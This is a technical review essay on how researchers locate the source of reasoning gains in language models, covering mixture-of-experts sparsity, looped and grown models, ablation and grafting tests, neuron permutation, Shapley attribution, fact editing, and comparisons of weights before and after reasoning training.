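A mixture-of-experts model can gain parameters with almost no extra computation per token, because each token still passes through only a few experts. *Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) tested how these extra parameters affect performance on one task that needs memory and another that needs reasoning.

For the memory task, models learned phone books with 100,000 to 3 million invented entries. The researchers recorded the largest book from which a model could recall numbers with at least 90% accuracy. This capacity tracked the total parameter count, regardless of how many parameters were active. A model with 42 million active parameters outperformed a dense model with ten times as many.

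For the reasoning task, models trained on a million examples had to find the shortest path between two points in a 50-point network. On this task, adding experts gave small, inconsistent improvements, and active parameters predicted accuracy better than total parameters.

A theorem in the paper helps explain the difference. It applies to a one-layer model that must decide whether any point in a network is directly linked to both a start and a destination. Attention has to combine the two lists of neighbours into a single vector, which is all the experts receive. If that vector is too narrow to hold the necessary information, adding experts cannot make up for it. The required width grows almost in proportion to the number of points.

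Adding experts also leaves fewer parameters for width when the total is fixed. A model with 64 experts has to be about one-eighth as wide as a dense model of the same total size. The proof covers only one layer, and a model with several layers might avoid the limit by dividing the work among them.

Jelassi and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models of up to 2.1 billion parameters, trained on about 65 billion tokens. On factual questions, expert and dense models with the same total parameter count scored about the same. On mathematics and common-sense questions, the expert models scored lower than dense models with the same total. The expert models also had a larger gap between their scores on math problems from the training data and on new ones, which suggests they had memorised more.

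These experiments cannot separate the effect of active parameters from the effect of width. Every token used two experts and depth was constant, so the number of active parameters rose only when the researchers made the model wider.

### When more experts make reasoning worse

Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) varied width and the number of experts separately in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*. Their models had 8 to 256 experts per layer and sent each token through 2 to 16 of them. The team trained all the models on 125 billion tokens of web text, mathematics and scientific writing.

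With width and the number of active experts fixed, adding experts kept lowering the training loss and improving scores on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. On GSM8K and a harder variant, scores improved up to some number of experts and then got worse. Models that sent each token through more experts did better on these math problems even when their training loss was the same. This is evidence that computation per token affects math performance separately from width.

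Reasoning accuracy peaked at about 20 training tokens per parameter, counting the parameters of all the experts. Adding experts lowers this ratio quickly. At a width of 2,048, one expert has about 25 million parameters in each of the 16 layers, or 0.4 billion in total. Sixteen experts therefore have about 6.4 billion parameters, which gives roughly 19 tokens per parameter. With 128 experts, the total rises to about 52 billion and the ratio drops to 2.4, while the number of active parameters barely changes. If each token goes to two experts and the load is even, each expert receives an eighth of the tokens when there are 16 experts and a sixty-fourth when there are 128.

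This supports Nakamura and colleagues' suggestion that experts in very sparse models see too little text to learn reasoning well. It also agrees with Roberts and colleagues' finding that code benefits more from extra data and factual knowledge more from extra parameters. Reinforcement learning on GSM8K raised scores overall but left the same rise and fall, as did taking the most common answer from 128 attempts.

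The training data contained GSM8K problems and imitations of them, which might have distorted the result. Without those data, the pattern was the same before reinforcement learning, though it changed somewhat afterwards. Lower learning rates and smaller initial weights also led to better reasoning among models with the same training loss.

The decline may not affect models trained on much more text. At the 18 trillion tokens used for Qwen2.5, a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter would allow 900 billion total parameters. These experiments do not show that 20 remains the best ratio at that scale, and Nakamura and colleagues expect that more data could favour models with more experts. Their result is better evidence about the balance between experts and data than about a maximum number of experts.

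The line between reasoning and memory is also less clear than it appears from these results. Jelassi and colleagues count HellaSwag, which asks a model to pick the most plausible continuation of a text, as a common-sense reasoning task. Nakamura and colleagues group it with memorisation, and their models' scores on it improved steadily as they added experts. The measurements do not conflict, since one team compared expert models with dense ones and the other added experts to a fixed design. But HellaSwag is weak evidence that experts help memory and not reasoning, because the teams disagree about which it tests. GSM8K and the phone-book and shortest-path tasks are less ambiguous.

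### Running the same layers again

A looped model passes its internal vectors through the same block of layers several times before it predicts a token. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) explains that this separates the depth of the computation from the parameter count. For example, running four layers three times gives the computational depth of twelve layers with the parameters of four.

Loops also suit chains of lookups because a looped model can store a fact once and use it on any pass. If one question requires looking up Robert's teacher at the first step and another requires it at the third, an ordinary model has to make that fact available in both early and late layers. This problem did not arise in Yao and colleagues' questions because they used five levels of people, so each fact was useful at only one position in the chain.

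Looping also resembles chain of thought, which *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) describes as a loop that writes one token per pass. The paper proves that a looped model can, in theory, reproduce such reasoning without writing it out. The intermediate results then exist only as vectors, which people cannot read directly.

*The 4th Dimension for Scaling Model Size* (2025) reports experiments in which reusing parameters significantly improved reasoning when the reuse was set up properly, but left how much knowledge a model could store almost unchanged. The paper concludes that knowledge capacity, unlike reasoning ability, is proportional to parameter count. This is hard to reconcile with any fixed parameter threshold for reasoning, although a looped block still needs enough parameters to carry out each step.

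The Ouro models apply the idea at a larger scale. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) presents versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 7.7 trillion tokens and run through four loops. They reportedly match models of up to 12 billion parameters on a wide range of tests. In controlled experiments, the advantage came from using knowledge better, not from storing more of it.

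The comparison with 12 billion parameters partly reflects extra computation. Four passes through 2.6 billion parameters take about as much computation as one pass through a model of 10 billion. Looping therefore saves memory but little computation, which makes the result less surprising than the parameter counts suggest. The models also come from different developers, so training data may account for some of the difference. The controlled experiments are better evidence of the effect of looping itself.

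Adding loops helps only up to a point. According to *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026), small models on artificial tasks could train with few loops and then use more when answering. This has not carried over well to general language models, which mostly work best with about as many loops as they had in training.

The apparent benefit of looping also depends on the baseline. A looped model does more computation than an ordinary model with the same parameter count, and has fewer parameters than an ordinary model of the same effective depth. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* notes that no scaling law yet matches parameters, computation and memory all at once. If a looped model outperforms an ordinary model with the same parameter count, extra parameters cannot explain the gain. It may come from the additional computation, from different weight values (training a block for repeated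 use changes what it learns), or from both.

### Models grown by adding layers

Developers can also train a small model first and then insert layers to make it deeper. The results are better evidence about the training method than about the new weights, even though developers know exactly which layers they added and when.

*On the Inductive Bias of Stacking Towards Improving Reasoning* (2024) describes gradual stacking, which grows a model during training by copying its last block of layers and placing the copy on top, so blocks A, B, C become A, B, C, C. The paper found that this disrupts the layers' normal roles, since the last layers usually do different work from the middle ones. Its own method, MIDAS, copies a middle block instead, which gives A, B, B, C. The process repeats until the model reaches its full depth.

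In models grown by gradual stacking, the copied layers still had very similar weights at the end of training. The researchers measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights point in exactly the same direction. A grown model therefore resembles a looped one, except that each copy has its own parameters and can specialise slightly. This resemblance may be why growth helps reasoning, but high similarity alone does not prove it.

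Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* that models grown from the middle use their depth more effectively than ordinary models. In ordinary models of a common design, layers in the second half contribute much less to the output than those in the first half, a problem known as the curse of depth. The grown models also developed blocks that could be swapped, which suggests that neighbouring blocks did similar work. A small change to MIDAS further improved results on reasoning tests.

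This makes unused depth a plausible reason why larger models sometimes reason no better than smaller ones. Two models can have the same number of layers and parameters but differ in how much their later layers contribute. When those layers contribute little, the parameter count, or even the layer count, overstates the depth the model uses.

The experiments still do not show that the added layers caused the gain. A new layer initially contains only copied values, so it adds no knowledge that the smaller model lacked. Further training usually changes the old layers as well as the new ones. If a model with layers A, B, C becomes A, B, B, C and solves more problems, the improvement may come from changes in A or C as well as from the second B.

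The grown model has the same number of parameters as an ordinary model of the same final shape, so any gain over that model can be attributed to the order of training but not to model size. Because the interchangeable blocks can swap places with little effect, it also makes little sense to call one of them the source of reasoning. To attribute the gain to the new layers, researchers would have to train them while keeping the old ones fixed, and compare the result with the original model after equal training.

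## What it takes to show that particular weights cause a gain

A claim that certain weights are responsible for a gain in reasoning can mean at least five different things, and an experiment that supports one may not settle the others. Researchers can compare individual weights directly only between versions of the same model. Even then, several different sets of weights may do equally well, or researchers may be unable to divide the credit among the weights.

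### Five claims about the same weights

Suppose that training has improved a base model. The five claims about a given set of its weights are:

- Training changed these weights more than the others.
- The trained model needs these weights. Researchers test this by ablation, for instance by setting the weights to zero.
- These weights are enough when transplanted. In a grafting test, researchers copy their trained values into the base model and leave everything else as it was.
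- Training only these weights is enough. Researchers freeze all the others and repeat the training.
- These weights carry out the computation that leads from the question to the answer.

A toy model with six weights shows how the claims come apart. Its task is to triple a positive number x:

output = max(s, t) × max(a, b) × e × x + u × z

The second input, z, belongs to another task and is zero in every tripling problem. Before training, a and b are 3, e is 1, and s, t and u are 0. The base model therefore answers 0 every time, although a and b could already triple a number. Training raises s to 1 and u to 5, and the model then answers 3x.

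| Weight | Role | Changed most | Needed | Enough when grafted | Enough when trained alone | Does the tripling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | reads z | yes | no | no | no | no |
| e | passes x on | no | yes | no | no | no |
| s | switches the result on | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| t | spare switch | no | no | no | yes | no |
| a | triples x, as does b | no | no | no | no | yes |

Setting a to zero does not reduce performance because b has the same effect. Training t alone would have worked as well as training s, but ordinary training happened to leave t at zero.

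No weight in the table passes only the grafting test. If copying trained values into the base model produces the gain, then training the same weights alone could in principle find values that work, though a particular training run might not. However, grafting can succeed even with weights that aren't necessary for the gain. If training had set both s and t to 1, copying either one into the base model would be enough to produce the gain, and removing only one from the trained model would not reduce it.

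Ablation tests whether a weight is needed for the whole ability, not whether it caused the gain. Setting e to zero ruins the model, but e has the same value before and after training, so it cannot explain the improvement. Returning a weight to its value before training is a better test of the gain, and in this model it would identify s and rule out e. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that results can depend on what replaces a disabled component's output, such as zero, an average or its value on a different input.

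### Grafting and partial training in real models

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, ran several of these tests on one small model, RoBERTa. They fine-tuned it on 13 classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, and then searched for a small set of weights to copy back into the pretrained model:

grafted weights = mask × fine-tuned weights + (1 − mask) × pretrained weights

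The mask is 1 for every copied weight and 0 for the rest. With the larger training sets, copying fewer than 8,500 weights, about 0.01% of the model, recovered more than 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy. Copying an equally small set of the weights that had changed most worked much worse.

Training only a model's biases, the constants that a layer adds to its results, gave 87.8% on a test of whether a sentence answers a question, compared with 88.0% for training all the parameters. But copying the biases out of an ordinarily fine-tuned model did not transfer the skill.

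The grafted weights also depended on the rest of the model. When Panigrahi and colleagues set all the other weights to zero instead of their pretrained values, even grafting 90% of the model failed. A successful graft of 0.01% therefore does not show that those weights do the classifying, and they may work more like the switch s.

Whether a small set existed depended on the training method. After fine-tuning with AdamW, a widely used optimizer for language models, the search found no small set that worked well, but it found one again when the researchers added a penalty on how far the weights moved.

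When training only some of a model's weights produces a gain, it is hard to credit those weights in particular unless training other sets fails. Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, drew 20 random sets of weights from Qwen2.5-1.5B, each with 1% of the model, and applied reinforcement learning to one set at a time. Nearly all matched or beat training the whole model on GSM8K and MATH500. Any two sets had only about 0.5% of their combined weights in common, so the result can't be explained by one special group of weights. The number of weights trained mattered more than which ones, and performance collapsed when the sets were extremely small. *SliceFine* (2025) likewise reports competitive results from training a random 1% of each matrix in models of 6 to 13 billion parameters.

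Which weights are trained can still affect the result. In *Pay Attention to Small Weights* (2025), fine-tuning the smallest weights of the language model BERT worked best on a sentiment task, random weights came next, and the largest weights did worst. An experiment that trains chosen weights therefore needs a control that trains the same number of random weights.

Ablation also needs an unrelated task as a control. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that disabling the components found for one task damaged performance on a second, unrelated task about as much as disabling the components found for the second task. The sets consisted largely of the same feed-forward blocks, which the models presumably need for almost everything. Individual neurons were more specific to a task, but which ones mattered varied from one example to the next.

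### Why neurons in separate models do not match

Grafting works only if each weight in one model has a counterpart in the other. Take a network with two neurons:

output = v₁ × max(0, w₁x) + v₂ × max(0, w₂x)

In model A, w₁ = 1 and v₁ = 2 for the first neuron, and w₂ = −1 and v₂ = 3 for the second. An input of 4 gives 8, and an input of −2 gives 6. Model B has the same two neurons in the opposite order, so w₁ = −1, v₁ = 3, w₂ = 1 and v₂ = 2. It gives the same output as A for every input, yet all four weights differ.

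Compared weight by weight, the two models would seem to have nothing in common. Copying w₁ from B into A breaks the network, which now outputs 0 for an input of 4 and 10 for an input of −2. Averaging the two models is worse, because w₁ and w₂ both become zero and so does every output.

Training does not fix which neuron ends up in which position, so two models trained from different random weights will generally have their neurons in different orders. One feed-forward layer of Qwen2.5-7B has 18,944 neurons, and the number of equivalent ways to order them has more than 72,000 digits. *DeepWeightFlow* (2026) traces this observation to 1990 work by Hecht-Nielsen and notes that attention heads can also be reordered. The size of a weight is partly arbitrary too, because doubling a neuron's weights in the up matrix and halving them in the down matrix leaves the layer's output unchanged.

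Researchers can sometimes restore the match between neurons in models of the same shape. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, developed algorithms that reorder one network's neurons to fit another's so that the two networks can be merged. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) describes one method, which lists each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights and looks for the pairing of neurons with the smallest total difference. According to *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026), blending two models along a straight line typically fails without such reordering but often works with it.

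The neurons in models of different sizes cannot all be matched one to one, because the larger model has neurons, and often layers, left over. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) describes more flexible transformations that can align transformers of different widths. But these transformations can mix several entries of a vector together, so they don't identify which of the larger model's weights the smaller one lacks.

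Fine-tuning avoids the problem because it starts from the base model's weights and usually changes them only slightly. Every weight keeps its position, so subtracting or exchanging weights makes sense. Models grown by adding layers are a partial exception to the rule about sizes, since each new layer starts as a copy of a known layer.

To compare separately trained models of different sizes, researchers have to look at functions or named components. They can check, for example, whether both models have attention heads that copy an earlier token, or whether exchanging the output projections, as Shao and Wu did, helps at both 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. These comparisons describe a type of component, so researchers cannot use them to trace the larger model's advantage to individual weights.

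### When the credit cannot be divided

Even within one model, the separate effects of two weight changes may not sum to their combined effect. Suppose that accuracy is 20% with neither change, 20% with either one alone and 60% with both. Adding either change alone to the base model doesn't raise accuracy, but removing either one from the trained model lowers it by 40 points. If each change's contribution is measured by removing it, the two contributions total 80 points, although the gain is only 40.

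The Shapley value, a method from game theory, splits the gain by averaging over the orders in which the changes could be added. With two changes, A and B, the formula is:

share of A = ½ × (accuracy with A − accuracy with neither) + ½ × (accuracy with both − accuracy with B)

This gives ½ × 0 + ½ × 40, or 20 points each. The shares now add up to the total gain, but they hide how the changes work together:

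| How A and B combine | Neither | Either alone | Both | Gain from adding A alone | Loss from removing A | Shapley share of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each needs the other | 20% | 20% | 60% | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| Each can replace the other | 20% | 60% | 60% | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| Independent | 20% | 40% | 40% + 20 = 60% | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The Shapley share is the same in all three cases, but it matches the effect of adding or removing A only in the last. In the other two, the share depends on a convention for splitting a joint effect, and a different convention could split it differently.

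In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured an interaction of this kind in GPT-2. The task was to complete sentences like "Mary and John went out, and John gave a book to" with the right name. Removing any one of three connections between components lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Removing any two lowered it from 100% to about 31%. One-at-a-time ablation would therefore attribute 0.4 points in total to the three connections, although removing all of them lowers accuracy by almost 69 points. A Shapley average attributes about 23 points to each.

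Calculating exact Shapley values soon becomes impractical because it requires testing every combination. The 28 output projections of Qwen2.5-7B would require 2<sup>28</sup> (about 268 million) accuracy measurements. Researchers can estimate the values from a sample of combinations, but a more precise estimate would still depend on a convention for dividing the gain.

### Locating a fact and changing it

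*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the natural assumption that the best place to edit a fact is where the model stores it. It used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

Causal tracing is a method for locating a fact in a model. In one example, the model reads "The Space Needle is in the city of" and gives "Seattle" a probability of 92.3%. Adding random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" reduces this to 0.1%. Researchers then repeat the noisy run, but restore the original vectors at one token in a few neighbouring layers. If the probability recovers, those vectors carry information about the fact.

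They then edited the model with ROME, which changes the down matrix of one feed-forward block, to make it give a chosen false answer, for example that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. If location mattered, edits should have worked best in the layers where tracing had found the fact. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation between tracing and edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8%.

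ROME succeeded almost completely at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, including erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation in edit success, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing and edit success were most clearly linked when the edit had to produce the true answer despite noise added to the subject, a task designed to resemble tracing.

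Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that only some happen to do so. If so, an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. Their experiments cover short factual prompts, not multi-step reasoning, but any graft or partial training could likewise improve the answers without changing the weights responsible for the errors.

Wang and Veitch (2025) found in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* that a weak editing method can make a location look special when it isn't. Earlier work had identified 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in a 7-billion-parameter model as important for truthful answers. With a simple edit, changing these heads worked far better than changing random ones. Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads, and editing random sets often worked just as well as editing the 16.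 They also tried editing 24 heads one at a time, and 5 of those single-head edits matched fine-tuning across the whole model.

### Several explanations for one network

It is also hard to show that certain weights carry out a computation because more than one account of how a network works may fit it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this with simpler logic in several ways. For example, it could compute whether at least one input is 1 and whether they are not both 1, or it could compute separately whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is 1.

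A circuit is a part of a network that reproduces the network's behaviour when everything else is off. In one study, a single network contained 85 perfect circuits, and each could be interpreted as a combination of logical steps in about 536 ways on average. In a larger set of networks, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons. Training one network on several tasks reduced the number, up to about four tasks, so a language model that performs thousands of tasks might have fewer explanations for each than its size suggests.

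Language models have more than one circuit for a task, though. Chen, Jin and colleagues searched GPT-2 repeatedly for circuits that complete the sentences about names, with a penalty for reusing connections. Two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 connections both scored 100%, although they shared only 96. Only 11 connections appeared in all 20 such circuits, but this common core alone still gave more than 90% accuracy. However, when the researchers split the task into two sentence patterns, they found good circuits for each that avoided the core's three most important connections.

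Circuits with different connections can perform the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the prompt, with tokens ranging from rare to common. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, yet each worked about equally well on the other's tokens. In the four larger models, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. The search method had apparently picked different subsets of interchangeable connections. This approach also allows comparison across model sizes without matching weights, because it tests the same function in every model.

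Some of the variation seems to reflect real differences in method. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found on one variant of a task carried over to another variant in fewer than half of the pairs tested. Researchers who find a circuit for one type of math problem would therefore have to test it on other types before calling it a circuit for reasoning.

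### Why some researchers still look for locations

Several of these critics still find localization useful. Chen, Jin and colleagues consider the circuits they found meaningful and causally relevant, but only one of many ways the model can do the task. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets researchers predict or control what a network does. Hase and colleagues say causal tracing showed that feed-forward blocks matter most at the last token of a subject's name, which is also where ROME's edits work best on average.

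Uniqueness also doesn't matter for some engineering purposes. *Localize-and-Stitch* (2024) combines several fine-tuned models by copying only a small region from each, and the method is useful even if other regions would have worked. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that common localization methods wrongly favour the parts of a model that pass a fact to the output over those that look it up, and reports that edits to the lookup parts are more robust.

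*Constructive Circuit Amplification* (Prakash, Ren and colleagues, 2025) is the most relevant study for reasoning. The researchers generated a correct and an incorrect solution to each of a set of math word problems, then searched for the token where the two began to lead to different answers. In one problem, after "6 girls were absent, but", the word "the" led to the right answer and "no" led to a wrong one. They then looked for attention heads and neurons that favoured the right word when amplified, and trained only those. Accuracy rose by up to 11.4 points, while training changed as little as 1.59% of model components and did little harm to scores on other tests.

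This shows that training a located set of weights can be enough to produce the gain but, given the results with random sets, it does not by itself show that the location was necessary. The test problems came from the same templates as the training problems, with different details, so the gain may not extend to unfamiliar kinds of problem.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, object that training changes which components are important. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3 8B on tasks including arithmetic and tracked which connections mattered. The important attention components changed considerably, even on a task that the model already did well, while the feed-forward components were more stable. Researchers who locate a skill before training and freeze everything else may therefore freeze components that the trained model would have come to use. On this view,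 localization works best for stored facts and less well for skills that depend on attention. The gains on math problems count against the strongest version of that objection, but Prakash and colleagues made at most 50 updates to each model, which may have been too few for the important components to change much.

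## Comparing and exchanging weights before and after reasoning training

Researchers who compare a model before and after reasoning training have traced the gain to different weights. One team points to the output projections, another to a block of neighbouring layers, and a third to weights with small gradients. Copying the chosen weights into another model raised scores in several experiments, mostly by a few points. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the teams copied different units into different models and used different tests.

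### How far each matrix moved

Shao and Wu first measured which matrices training had changed most. They used reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters that DeepSeek made by distilling R1 into Qwen and Llama models. For each matrix, they calculated the L2 distance between the versions before and after training, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes. The output projections changed most at every size except 1.5 billion parameters, where they came second. At 14 and 32 billion, they changed at least twice as much as any other type of matrix. The feed-forward matrices have several times as many weights contributing to the sum, so matrix size does not explain this result.

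He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, found a simple pattern that may explain much of this distance. They used singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix W as

W = U Σ Vᵀ

V contains a set of perpendicular input directions, and U contains the output directions that match them. The diagonal matrix Σ contains the singular values, which set how strongly W stretches each direction. He and Cao divided the singular values after training by those before it. The ratios were nearly the same within each matrix and across layers, so a single factor describes each type of matrix:

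| Starting model | Output projections, reasoning version | Other six matrix types, reasoning version | Output projections, instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 1.36 | 0.95–0.97 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1.38 | 0.97–0.98 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.41 | 0.99–1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.40 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

In the reasoning models, the output projections grew by 36% to 41%, while the other matrices hardly changed in scale. In the instruction-tuned models, the output projections changed by about the same factor as the other matrices.

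Growth of this kind is enough to produce a large L2 distance. If every singular value of a matrix grows by 38%, its norm also grows by 38%, so the distance between the old and new matrices must be at least 38% of the old norm. For the other matrix types, the same argument gives a minimum distance of only 5% or less. But scaling is not the whole explanation. Pure scaling would give a single peak in Shao and Wu's plot of the relative change of each weight, and the output projections had two peaks where the other matrices had one.

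All four reasoning models in the table, and those of Shao and Wu, come from DeepSeek's distillation, so the growth may reflect DeepSeek's training procedure more than reasoning in general. Smaller weights earlier in the layer can also offset a larger output projection. The value matrices shrank by 5% at most, which offsets little. But the vectors entering the layer also pass through normalisation weights, which Shao and Wu found to differ substantially between the base and reasoning versions of the larger models.

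### Rotations within each matrix

He and Cao also found that training turns the input and output directions of a matrix in nearly the same way. They approximate the trained matrix as

W after training ≈ (UQ)(αΣ)(VQ)ᵀ

where α is the scaling factor and Q is a rotation. Each matrix has its own Q, which applies to both of its sides. The pattern appears in instruction-tuned models as well as reasoning models, and He and Cao report it for reinforcement learning too. Unlike the growth of the output projections, it doesn't single out any part of the model.

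Undoing the rotation on one side of every attention matrix reduced accuracy to 0% on all four tests, for both the reasoning model and the instruction-tuned one. When that side was instead rebuilt with the rotation from the other side, the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 61.5% on GSM8K, close to its original 62.9%. The paper concludes that the rotations encode the core of what a model learns in post-training.

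The collapse is weak evidence for that conclusion, because a tiny change to a matrix can rotate its singular directions by a large angle. For example, suppose a matrix with rows (1.01, 0) and (0, 0.99) changes to one with rows (1, 0.01) and (0.01, 1). No entry moves by more than 0.01, and the singular values remain 1.01 and 0.99, but the singular directions rotate by 45 degrees on both sides. Combining the new output directions with the old input directions gives a matrix with rows of roughly (0.71, 0.70) and (0.71, −0.70), which resembles neither original. Restoring the old directions on only one side can therefore break a model whose weights had barely changed, regardless of what the training had taught it.

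### Exchanging one type of matrix

The exchange of output projections at 1.5 billion parameters was one of three that Shao and Wu tried. Each time they copied a different set of matrices from DeepSeek's reasoning model into its base, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and tested the hybrid on AIME 2024:

| Weights from the reasoning model | Problems solved, out of 30 | Average answer length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
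| None | 2 | 2,421 |
| Output projections | 6 | 5,418 |
| Query, key and value matrices | 0 | 2,058 |
| Feed-forward blocks | 0 | 15,532 |
| All | 7 | 11,892 |

On the problem about Aya's walk, the model with new output projections produced the correct answer, 204 minutes. The model with new query, key and value matrices produced 12, and the model with new feed-forward blocks repeated phrases about walking speeds.

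The output projections recovered four of the five extra problems that the reasoning model solved. This could be chance, because if two equally good models differ on four problems, one of them will solve all four one time in eight.

The failures of the other two exchanges are harder to interpret. Exchanging all the feed-forward blocks, which contain most of a model's weights, combines sets of weights that were each trained to work with different ones. If the hybrid produces nonsense, we learn that the parts are incompatible, but not whether the feed-forward blocks contributed to the reasoning model's success.

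At 7 billion parameters, the exchange brought no notable gain but still lengthened the answers. Shao and Wu attribute the lack of gain to the normalisation weights, but copying those as well did not help. The longer answers fit He and Cao's argument that enlarged output projections concentrate a model's probability on a few tokens. The model then becomes less likely to choose the token that ends the answer when the choice between stopping and continuing is uncertain. If so, the exchange may mainly transfer a tendency to keep writing, which helps only a model that can use the extra steps.

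He and Cao tested the role of scaling by replacing all the singular values of the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with those of its base model, multiplied by a chosen factor. The reasoning model's score rose from 62.9% to 69.5% on GSM8K and from 32.7% to 41.5% on MATH500. Singular values from Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has the same shape but different pretraining, reduced both scores to zero. The model therefore needs the proportions between singular values that its own pretraining produced, but not their exact values after reasoning training. The scores may have risen because the test cut off answers at 1,024 tokens, which favoured shorter ones.

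### Training only the output projections

For larger models, Shao and Wu trained a selected part of the model instead of copying weights. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 14 and 32 billion parameters on 1,000 worked solutions, freezing different parts in each run. One of their tests was GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Parts trained | 32B: AIME 2024 | 32B: MATH500 | 32B: GPQA | 14B: AIME 2024 | 14B: MATH500 | 14B: GPQA |
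|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 83.6% | 48.5% | 13.3% | 81.0% | 44.9% |
| Embeddings and output head | 20.0% | 75.6% | 44.4% | 13.3% | 72.2% | 41.4% |
| The same, plus output projections | 36.7% | 89.0% | 52.0% | 26.6% | 84.8% | 48.5% |
| The same, plus all attention matrices | 30.0% | 88.6% | 52.5% | 23.3% | 85.4% | 49.0% |
| Everything | 36.7% | 90.6% | 59.1% | 26.6% | 87.2% | 53.0% |

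Every run also trained the normalisation weights. Training the output projections as well brought both models level with full training on AIME and close to it on MATH500. At 32 billion parameters, this was more than three times as fast as full training. Full training still scored higher on GPQA, by 7.1 points for the larger model and 4.5 for the smaller one.

Training converged only when the embeddings and output head were trained along with the output projections. The embeddings and output head add 1.5 billion trained parameters, nearly as many as the 1.7 billion in the larger model's output projections. Training them without the output projections made the models worse on MATH500 and GPQA. The apparent contribution of the output projections therefore depends on the baseline. When they were trained too, the larger model scored 13.4 points higher on MATH500 than in the run without them, but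 only 5.4 points higher than before training.

The experiment also lacks a run that trains another part of similar size. The query matrices would be a natural choice, since in Qwen2.5-14B they have the same shape as the output projections. Training the query, key and value matrices along with the output projections brought no clear benefit, but that does not show that training them without the output projections would have failed. Given Adewuyi and colleagues' results with random sets containing 1% of a model's weights, many other choices could plausibly work as well.

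Shao and Wu see overfitting in the training loss of the fully trained models and argue that the feed-forward blocks were memorising the examples. The test scores show little sign of harm, since full training matched or beat every partial run on all three tests.

Shao and Wu's last test disabled one type of matrix at a time in layers 5 to 30 of Qwen2.5-32B. With the output projections set to zero or to random numbers, the model still held a sensible conversation. With the query, key or feed-forward matrices disabled, it produced nonsense. They conjecture that the output projections mainly serve reasoning and the other parts conversation. However, the published result covers one conversation and no reasoning problems, so it does not test whether reasoning needs the output projections. They describe these observations as weaker than the rest.

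### Copying a block of neighbouring layers

Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, divided the model by layer and copied every matrix in a chosen block. They used six sets of models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, each set containing a base, an instruction-tuned and a reasoning version. Three of the reasoning models are DeepSeek distillations from the Qwen and Llama families. The other three are from Mistral's Ministral family, and their training included reinforcement learning.

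To choose the block, they compared how the base and reasoning versions process 87 problems from MATH500. They recorded vectors at 11 points in every layer and compared each pair of points with centred kernel alignment, which is high when two points arrange the same tokens in a similar pattern. A method from brain research called diffusion-map embedding then placed all the points along a line, with similar points close together. After aligning the lines of the two versions, Lee and colleagues calculated for each layer

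displacement = | average position in the reasoning model − average position in the base model |

and smoothed the result over three layers. They selected the longest run of layers in which displacement stayed above 70% of its maximum. For Llama they raised the cutoff to 85%, because 70% would have selected 15 of its 32 layers. The resulting blocks cover 15% to 35% of each model's layers.

They then copied each block from the reasoning model into the instruction-tuned version, without further training. The table gives accuracy before and after, averaged over three rounds of answers, with layers numbered from zero:

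| Model | Layers copied | The 87 problems | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 16–24 of 26 | 78.9% → 82.8% | 26.7% → 35.8% | 13.1% → 25.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 12–18 of 28 | 78.2% → 78.9% | 11.9% → 17.5% | 10.0% → 17.5% |
| Ministral 8B | 25–31 of 34 | 83.1% → 83.9% | 35.6% → 43.1% | 27.2% → 29.7% |
| Llama 8B | 15–22 of 32 | 41.0% → 47.9% | 5.0% → 3.1% | 0.8% → 1.7% |
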